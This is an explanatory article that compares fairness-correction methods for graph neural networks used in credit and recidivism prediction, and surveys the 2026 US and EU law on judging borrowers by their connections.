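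Suppose 40 of 100 minority applicants would repay a loan. The lender approves 30 of the 100, of whom 24 would repay, and approves half of majority applicants. To close the 20-point gap in approval rates, it must approve 20 of the 70 minority applicants it rejected. Only 16 of those 70 would repay, so choosing at random adds about five borrowers who will repay and 15 who will default. The approval rate among minority applicants who would repay rises from 60% to 71%, at considerable cost to the lender and to the people who default.

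Choosing the rejected applicants with the highest scores would usually work better than choosing at random, but it means applying a lower cutoff to the minority. With random selection, though, two minority applicants with identical files can get different answers.

Merchant and Castillo found that small fractions help most when the minority is small and the model is strongly biased. They also developed a method that transforms features and edges before training, and compared both methods with existing ones on four datasets and three types of GNN. No intervention gave the best trade-off in every case.

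### How do the methods compare?

Kariotakis and Konar's October 2026 results are the broadest recent comparison. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then the demographic parity gap in points, averaged over 20 runs. A dash means the method ran out of memory or took too long.

| Method | Credit | Recidivism | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP, no correction | 80.9% / 3.5 | 67.1% / 18.4 | 67.6% / 5.2 | 67.7% / 6.6 |
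| FairProp | 80.8% / 0.4 | 66.8% / 3.5 | 67.2% / 0.7 | 67.3% / 0.2 |
| FairGNN | 79.9% / 2.9 | 54.0% / 10.8 | 53.9% / 5.0 | 52.8% / 4.4 |
| NIFTY | 80.2% / 10.1 | 68.1% / 19.8 | 65.5% / 11.5 | 64.7% / 4.7 |
| FMP | 81.2% / 3.5 | 69.8% / 19.1 | 65.8% / 3.9 | 65.3% / 1.7 |
| FairGAT | 79.4% / 1.2 | 67.8% / 15.1 | 69.4% / 2.0 | 68.6% / 2.3 |
| FairSAD | 78.1% / 0.4 | 63.4% / 10.0 | – | – |
| FairGP | 81.6% / 3.3 | 68.0% / 6.4 | – | – |
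| FairINV | 79.2% / 7.2 | 67.3% / 21.1 | 63.1% / 8.0 | 62.4% / 5.6 |

FairProp cut the gap from 3.5 to 0.4 points on Credit, with a 0.1-point loss of accuracy, and from 18.4 to 3.5 on Recidivism, with a 0.3-point loss. FairGAT, which gives less weight to edges that contribute to disparity, was 2.2 points more accurate than FairProp on Pokec-z and had a gap of only 2.0. FairGP, which splits the graph into parts, was 1.2 points more accurate than FairProp on Recidivism but had a gap of 6.4. FairSAD, which isolates sensitive information in a separate part of the representation, matched FairProp's gap on Credit, but its accuracy was almost exactly the 77.9% achieved by predicting that nobody will default.

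The Recidivism result is striking because so many decisions must have changed. If the two racial groups are about equal in size, narrowing the gap by 15 points requires changing the prediction for at least 7% of people. Accuracy barely changed, so the new predictions corrected nearly as many errors as they introduced. Most of the people affected were probably borderline cases, whose outcomes the uncorrected model could barely predict.

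Both datasets are constructed graphs, with exactly five edges for every person. Kariotakis and Konar cite sources for the Bail data when they describe Recidivism, but Recidivism's 6,172 people match the Compas data on American offenders, not the 18,876 defendants in Bail. The two Pokec graphs contain real friendships, and FairProp's gains came with a 0.4-point drop in accuracy on each. The sensitive attribute in this version of Pokec is gender, not region.

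Lin and colleagues compared some of the same methods and reported both fairness measures. Their version of Pokec-z is a smaller sample with region as the sensitive attribute. The BeMap row uses plain averaging.

| Method | Pokec-z accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | NBA accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no correction | 70.6% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 72.2% | 4.0 | 13.1 |
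| FairDrop | 67.5% | 9.5 | 7.9 | 70.8% | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| EDITS | 67.3% | 10.4 | 9.0 | 66.2% | 18.2 | 13.2 |
| FairGNN | 65.7% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| NIFTY | 67.6% | 8.8 | 7.0 | 60.8% | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| FMP | 72.1% | 5.0 | 1.7 | 67.6% | 31.4 | 27.2 |
| BeMap | 68.9% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 67.8% | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Neither of the methods that edit the graph, FairDrop and EDITS, reduced the parity gap on either dataset. FMP was the most accurate method on Pokec-z, but on the basketball dataset its parity gap was almost eight times that of the uncorrected GCN. FairGNN did well on the basketball dataset but lost 5 points of accuracy on Pokec-z.

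In Yang and colleagues' tests with a GCN, FairSIN reduced the parity gap from 3.8 to 0.6 points on Pokec-n and from 6.9 to 4.6 on Bail, and accuracy rose slightly on both. NIFTY reduced the gap on Pokec-n from 3.8 to 1.2 but increased it on Pokec-z from 4.0 to 6.5, although the two graphs come from the same social network.

In all three papers, the proposed method has the smallest parity gap or ties for it. This can happen without any impropriety, because researchers know their own method best and often run rivals with published or default settings, which may suit a different copy of the data. Lin and colleagues used such settings, as did Kariotakis and Konar where they were available. A method's results in someone else's paper are therefore usually a better guide, but FairProp is too new to have any here.

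### Does a smaller parity gap mean fewer unequal errors?

Reducing one fairness gap often reduces the other, but not reliably. On Bail, Yang and colleagues found that EDITS lowered a GCN's parity gap slightly, from 6.9 to 6.6 points, but raised its equal opportunity gap from 5.3 to 7.5. That rise is not much larger than the variation between runs, but it certainly isn't an improvement. When they applied FairGNN to GraphSAGE on the same data, the parity gap rose from 1.1 to 1.9 points and the equal opportunity gap fell from 2.6 to 1.7. NIFTY removed two thirds of the parity gap on Pokec-n but left the equal opportunity gap almost unchanged.

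The measures can diverge in this way when recorded outcomes differ between the groups, as in the earlier example of 20 applicants. Kariotakis and Konar report only the parity gap for FairProp and name equal opportunity as future work. Nobody knows yet whether reducing the parity gap from 18.4 to 3.5 points on Recidivism made errors more or less equal.

### Who bears the cost in accuracy?

Suppose 900 majority and 100 minority applicants seek loans, 80% of the majority and 40% of the minority would repay, and a lender can identify exactly who would. If it approves only those people, it approves 720 majority and 40 minority applicants, so the parity gap, the difference in approval rates, is 40 percentage points. The way to close the gap with the fewest errors is to approve 80% of the minority as well, which adds 40 people who will default.

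| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 40 points | 0 |
| Accuracy, everyone | 100% | 96% |
| Accuracy, majority | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, minority | 100% | 60% |

An overall loss of 4 points can therefore hide a loss of 40 points for the minority. A method that minimises total errors will tend to produce this result, because changing decisions in the smaller group adds fewer errors. By the same arithmetic, if the smaller group were a tenth of the people in Credit, FairProp's overall loss of 0.1 points would mean a loss of at most 1 point for that group, unless accuracy for everyone else had improved. The tables in these comparisons do not give accuracy by group, so readers cannot check this.

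Kariotakis and Konar also see a problem with correcting scores only once, after the last round. If the minority is 10% of the population and the gap in mean scores is 0.4, the correction moves minority members' scores by 0.36 and majority members' scores by 0.04. They conclude that "utility is sacrificed almost entirely on the minority side", and give this as a reason to correct after every round. Correcting after every round moves the scores of people with many cross-group contacts less than the scores of people whose contacts are mostly within their own group.

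The argument is weaker than it looks. In a graph where everyone has the same number of contacts, neither averaging nor the correction changes the overall mean. Both groups therefore end with the same average scores whether the lender corrects once or ten times, and the minority's average shift is just as large. Repeated correction only redistributes the shift within each group. A shift in scores also doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, since moving everyone by the same amount changes no lending decisions once the lender adjusts its cutoff. Accuracy depends on how many people in each group end up on the wrong side of that cutoff.

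The overall loss of accuracy is not always small either. When Kariotakis and Konar used the German data to predict a credit score instead of a yes-or-no outcome, equalising the group means raised the average error by 19%. Allowing a small difference between the means reversed part of that increase.

### Can the system still tell the groups apart?

Post-processing can bring the parity gap to zero without changing the network's representations. Any separation between the groups in those representations remains, and it can produce a new gap when someone reuses them for another purpose, such as setting interest rates.

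Methods that alter the representations may also leave traces of group membership. FairProp equalises the groups' means but not their spreads. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed values with a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 3 in group B. A lender that approves everyone above zero accepts half of each group. If it raises the cutoff to 1 for a larger loan, it accepts 16% of group A and 37% of group B. Someone who guesses "group B" for every value more than 1.57 from zero, and "group A" for the rest, will be right 74% of the time.

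Kariotakis and Konar acknowledge the problem and have tested a penalty on the spread within groups. They used it for link prediction in citation networks, where the "sensitive attribute" was whether a paper's topic had an odd or even number. The parity gap fell to zero only when the penalty was so strong that the predictions were useless. Pushing everyone towards their group's mean removes the differences between individuals that a prediction depends on.

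Yang and colleagues measured how well a classifier could identify a person's group at different stages. Adding FairSIN's features made identification much harder. One round of ordinary averaging then made it easier, though still harder than with the original data. Their full method therefore repeats the correction at every layer and adds an adversary.

### When the lender doesn't know the group

Nearly all these methods need each person's sensitive attribute, but lenders often can't collect it. The American card issuers described earlier, for example, can't collect data on race. The methods differ in when they need the attribute.

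| Method | Needs the group of people in the training data | Needs the new applicant's group |
|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | Yes, for some of them | No |
| FairSIN, version that changes only the input features | Yes | No |
| FMP, FairProp | Yes | Yes |
| Random approval of rejected applicants | No | Yes |

A lender could train FairGNN on a research sample of volunteers who had stated their race, and then score new applicants without asking their race. FairProp can't be used this way, because its correction depends on the applicant's group. Two applicants from different groups who have the same score before the correction will have different scores after it.

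When people's sensitive attributes are missing from the data, a model can estimate them. FairGNN includes a GNN that does this. Merchant and Castillo call this partly circular, since it uses one ordinary GNN to make a sensitive prediction in order to repair another GNN.

Errors in the estimates also weaken any correction. Suppose two groups are equal in size and the lender guesses a share $q$ of people's groups correctly, with errors unrelated to their scores. Shifting scores so that the guessed groups have equal means then removes only $(2q-1)^2$ of the true gap. This is 44% of the gap when 83% of guesses are right, the accuracy available from ten contacts in the lending example, and 14% when 69% are right. In both cases, the lender would see no gap between its guessed groups.

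FairINV doesn't use the sensitive attribute at all. It infers groups from the data and uses invariant learning, which looks for patterns that predict the outcome equally well in every group. One round of training might therefore protect several characteristics at once, but the inferred groups may not correspond to race or sex. In Kariotakis and Konar's tests, FairINV's parity gap was 2.7 to 3.7 points larger than that of uncorrected APPNP on three of the four datasets. FairINV may have started from a different network with larger gaps, so these results don't show that it widened them, but they give a lender little reason to rely on it.

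Even a lender that trains without the attribute needs it for a sample of people if it wants to know whether the method worked.

### Compared with leaving out the graph

A lender can also avoid transmitted bias by ignoring connections. The next table compares the MLP results of Qian and colleagues, discussed earlier, with those of Yang and colleagues, listing accuracy, parity gap and equal opportunity gap in that order.

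| Model | Bail | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, no graph (Qian and colleagues) | 88.1% / 0.8 / 4.4 | 67.4% / 6.6 / 8.7 |
| GCN, no correction | 87.6% / 6.9 / 5.3 | 68.6% / 3.8 / 2.9 |
| GCN with FairSIN | 87.7% / 4.6 / 2.8 | 69.3% / 0.6 / 0.4 |
| GraphSAGE, no correction | 88.1% / 1.1 / 2.6 | 69.0% / 3.1 / 2.2 |

The two papers' results for an uncorrected GCN differ by 3 points in accuracy on Bail and 4 points in parity gap on Pokec-n, so only large differences in this table mean much. On Bail, whose edges come from the defendants' own records, dropping the graph or switching to GraphSAGE, unlike FairSIN, removes most of the parity gap without lowering accuracy. A researcher who compared FairSIN only with an uncorrected GCN would miss both simpler options.

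On Pokec-n, where the edges are real friendships, the corrected graph network looks better on every measure than the MLP, which ignores the graph. Ignoring the graph leaves in place any bias in the features and recorded outcomes. If friendships help predict the outcome, a corrected graph model could in principle be both more accurate and more equal than one that ignores them.

But the MLP in that comparison had no correction. An adversary, a shift of group means or a change to the finished decisions works just as well without a graph, so a fair test would give both models the same remedy. This is easy with FairProp, because when $\gamma$ is 1, each round keeps only the starting scores and the method becomes an MLP with equalised group means. Kariotakis and Konar's theory allows that setting, but the credit and recidivism results above use only 0.1 and 0.3. Running FairProp with $\gamma$ set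 to 1 on the same data would show how much accuracy a lender loses by ignoring an applicant's connections when both models treat the groups equally.

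## What does the law say about judging people by their connections?

Since July 21, 2026, American consumer-credit rules have let lenders judge borrowers by their connections even if this lowers approval rates for women or minorities, as long as the lenders do not intend that result. Two lawsuits are challenging the change. Since November 20, 2026, the European Union has forbidden lenders to use data from social networks when they check whether a consumer can repay, but the ban does not clearly cover data on phone calls or payments.

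### Why the question turns on disparate impact

Someone who accuses a lender of discrimination can usually argue either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means the lender treated her worse because of her race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means a neutral policy hurts her group more than others without a good enough reason, whatever the lender intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment. The company's diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black than white workers and had no proven connection to the jobs.

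An applicant scored by a graph model seldom has grounds to argue disparate treatment, because the model usually contains no rule about race or sex and the people who built it may not know that averaging over neighbours separates the groups. Often she can show only that approval rates differ between groups. If unequal effects don't count under the law, she probably has no case, however large the difference.

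### How the United States removed the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has banned lending discrimination by sex and marital status since 1974, and by race, religion, national origin and age, among other things, since 1976. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, recognised disparate impact from 1977, calling it the "effects test". Under this test, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with less disparity.

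That last condition resembles the comparison with an MLP baseline. A lender would have had trouble defending its use of a graph if a model without one predicted default equally well and treated the groups more equally. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues found that contacts' arrears added nothing to bank data and calling behaviour, which would have supported the claim that the two models predicted equally well.

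The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, removed the effects test on April 22, 2026. It adopted the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court had held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions, not only to people's state of mind, and that reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB's main argument in the rule is that ECOA contains no such wording.

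| Law | Key wording | Has the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act, employment | "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act, sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable" a home | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act, home loans | "discriminate against any person … because of race" | Yes |
| Age discrimination law, hiring and pay | discriminate "because of such individual's age" | No |
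| ECOA | discriminate "on the basis of race" | Not decided |

The Court's reading of the home-loan provision is the most awkward precedent for the CFPB, because the provision is worded much like ECOA and also governs lending. The agency replies that the Court barely explained that reading and relied on an older case in which nearby wording did refer to effects. The Fair Housing Act also exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if neutral factors could never lead to liability. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, cover practices such as asking about marital status, which would otherwise count as different treatment.

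A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs*. The CFPB considers a committee report too weak a basis for an effects test that the statute's text doesn't contain. It also worries that lenders would balance their decisions by race to avoid being sued, which it says raises constitutional concerns. It adds that the test could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit.

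### The case against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, sued on May 27, 2026, with the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The companies help lenders test their models for discrimination and say they have already lost work because of the rule, so they have both relevant expertise and a commercial interest in the outcome.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs* to describe barriers that discriminate in practice. The CFPB answers that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably. That weakens the claim that Congress chose "on the basis of" for a special meaning, but it doesn't explain why the Court read similar wording about home loans more broadly.

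The plaintiffs also point out that regulators accepted disparate-impact claims for nearly fifty years, and that Congress did not pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The regulators' long practice is better evidence than the failed bills, since a bill can fail for many reasons. Two federal appeals courts have also found that ECOA covers disparate impact, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding the question.

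Another dispute concerns a clause on punitive damages, under which courts consider how intentional a lender's violation was. Opponents of the rule told the CFPB that the clause would make no sense if every violation had to be intentional. The agency replied that intent comes in degrees, from recklessness to a deliberate plan.

The complaint's most relevant argument for graph models concerns automated lending. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that a model can "bake in" earlier discrimination through the data it uses for prediction, such as the school friendships described earlier. This danger is a good reason to want an effects test, but it does not show whether Congress enacted one.

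The complaint also challenges how the CFPB made the rule, including the 32-day comment period, an alleged lack of evidence that the old rule caused problems, and the legal authority of its acting director. If the plaintiffs win only on these points, the court could strike down the rule without deciding what ECOA means.

A decision is unlikely before 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. The losing side will probably appeal, according to the blog, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

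Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA in the meantime, because courts decide for themselves what a statute means. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later overturns it. Someone refused a loan in late 2026 may therefore get nothing even if these cases later succeed.

### What American lenders still have to do

Intentional discrimination remains illegal, even when a lender uses a substitute for race or sex. The new commentary covers neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if a lender "designed or applied" them intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A bank that chose payment data because they reveal ethnicity would break this rule. It is much less clear whether a bank would break it by choosing the data to predict default, discovering that they widen the racial gap, and continuing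 to use them. The CFPB declined to say what evidence would prove intent and left that to the courts.

The commentary also restricts what a credit-scoring system can use: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." An American lender could not safely copy the German benchmark graph, because its edges were computed partly from gender. A statistically sound system may use age as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them, so a lender could mark down the 24-year-old in the opening example for being young.

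The same restriction rules out using FairProp or FMP to correct for race or sex, because both methods need the new applicant's group. Removing the graph, or using a method that needs no demographic data when it scores new applicants, carries less legal risk.

Lenders must still give specific reasons when they refuse credit, because the 2026 rule did not amend that part of Regulation B. If missed payments by an applicant's contacts were a main reason for a refusal, a notice that mentioned only "insufficient credit history" would be inaccurate. This duty helps applicants find out that a lender judged them by other people's behaviour, but it does not stop the lender from doing so.

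Other laws still recognise disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the CFPB acknowledges it has no authority over that law or over state laws. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed abolishing its own disparate-impact regulation, a proposal the National Consumer Law Center opposed in its *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026). Abolishing the regulation would weaken federal enforcement, but it could not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. States can also act, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with Earnest over the use of college default rates. For credit cards and personal loans, an applicant's protection therefore depends heavily on where she lives.

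### Does the European ban cover calls and payments?

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on credit agreements* (Directive 2023/2225) covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including buy-now-pay-later credit but not mortgages. Member states have to put its requirements into national law, so details can vary between countries.

Article 18(3) requires lenders to base their checks on information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The information must be relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate to the loan. Lenders may get it from internal or external sources, but "social networks shall not be considered as an external source". Under Article 19(5), lenders also may not process personal data from social networks if they find it in credit databases.

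These provisions clearly prohibit what Lenddo did with Facebook friends. For other kinds of connection, the general requirements in Article 18(3) may matter more than the ban. The table gives one reading of the text, and courts could interpret it differently.

| Information | Covered by the social-network ban? | Allowed by the general requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Friends on Facebook | Yes | No |
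| Records of whom the applicant calls | Not clearly | Doubtful |
| The applicant's own income and payments | No | Yes |
| Repayment records of people she pays | Not clearly | Doubtful |
| Similarity to past borrowers, computed from permitted financial data | No | Probably |

The ban may not cover phone records, because "social network" in everyday language means a service such as Facebook, although a sociologist would also use the term for a record of calls. Even if calls are not covered, a lender would have to explain how the debts of an applicant's contacts are information about her own economic circumstances. It could argue that they help to predict whether she will repay, but the directive also requires the information to be necessary, which is hard to show if her bank records predict default equally well.

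Similarity graphs are easier to defend because their edges need not represent real relationships. Any statistical score is based partly on how people similar to the applicant behaved in the past, so banning that would outlaw most credit scoring. The lender still could not build the graph from what Article 18(3) calls special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age.

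The wording of Article 18(3) may also leave a gap, because it excludes social networks only as an external source. A social media company that offered loans might argue that its own users' connections are internal data. The directive's preamble weakens that argument, since it says lenders should not use information from social networks to assess creditworthiness at all. A payment app that lets people see their friends' purchases would be another difficult case.

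European law also has a version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. Separate directives on race and sex prohibit neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage in access to services, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU therefore still has a test similar to the one the CFPB removed from Regulation B.

When an automated system assesses an applicant, she can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a person to review the decision. A lender that uses connections could find it hard to give this explanation without revealing other people's finances. If the applicant has only three contacts in the lender's files, telling her that their missed payments lowered her score also reveals something about their debts.

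### The AI Act and the rules for platforms

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, though it exempts those that detect financial fraud. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Lenders must assess how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which would help them test a model when they wouldn't otherwise know anyone's group.

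These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The later date would probably apply to a hospital that used a population graph for diagnosis. Existing medical-device law applies in the meantime. The AI Act does not cover research that never reaches patients.

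The Digital Services Act is the main European law on recommenders. It requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer an option that is not based on profiling, and assess each year whether their systems threaten fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. The Act does not require platforms to give women or minorities equal visibility. The option without profiling might not help them either, since a platform could simply show everyone the most popular accounts.

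### One lender under both systems

Suppose a bank connects customers who have paid one another and uses a GNN to score applicants for personal loans. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups. The bank also tests a model that uses only the applicant's own account.

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap in approval rates | Borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
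| With the payment network | 600 | 450 | 15 points | 5% |
| Without it | 570 | 480 | 9 points | 5% |

Both models approve 1,050 people and have the same default rate, so the network brings the bank no benefit, but it reduces loans to group B by 30. Under the old American effects test, applicants from group B would have had a strong case, because the bank could meet its business need equally well with a smaller gap between the groups.

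Under the revised Regulation B, the bank can keep the network unless someone proves that the bank intended to disadvantage group B. It must tell rejected applicants if their payment connections were a main reason for the refusal. A state that recognises disparate impact could still sue, and so could applicants if the bank used the same model for mortgages.

In the EU, the bank may examine an applicant's own payments but would find it hard to justify using other customers' repayment records. The social-network ban might not apply, because the data come from the bank's own accounts. But the bank's own test suggests that it doesn't need the network, which counts against using it under both Article 18(3) and the law on indirect discrimination.

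The result would be less clear if using the network reduced defaults from 5% to 3%. In Europe, or in an American state with an effects test, the bank could then argue that no model with a smaller gap works as well. A court would have to decide whether the improvement justifies the larger gap, and neither Regulation B's old test nor the directive specifies how large an improvement is enough.
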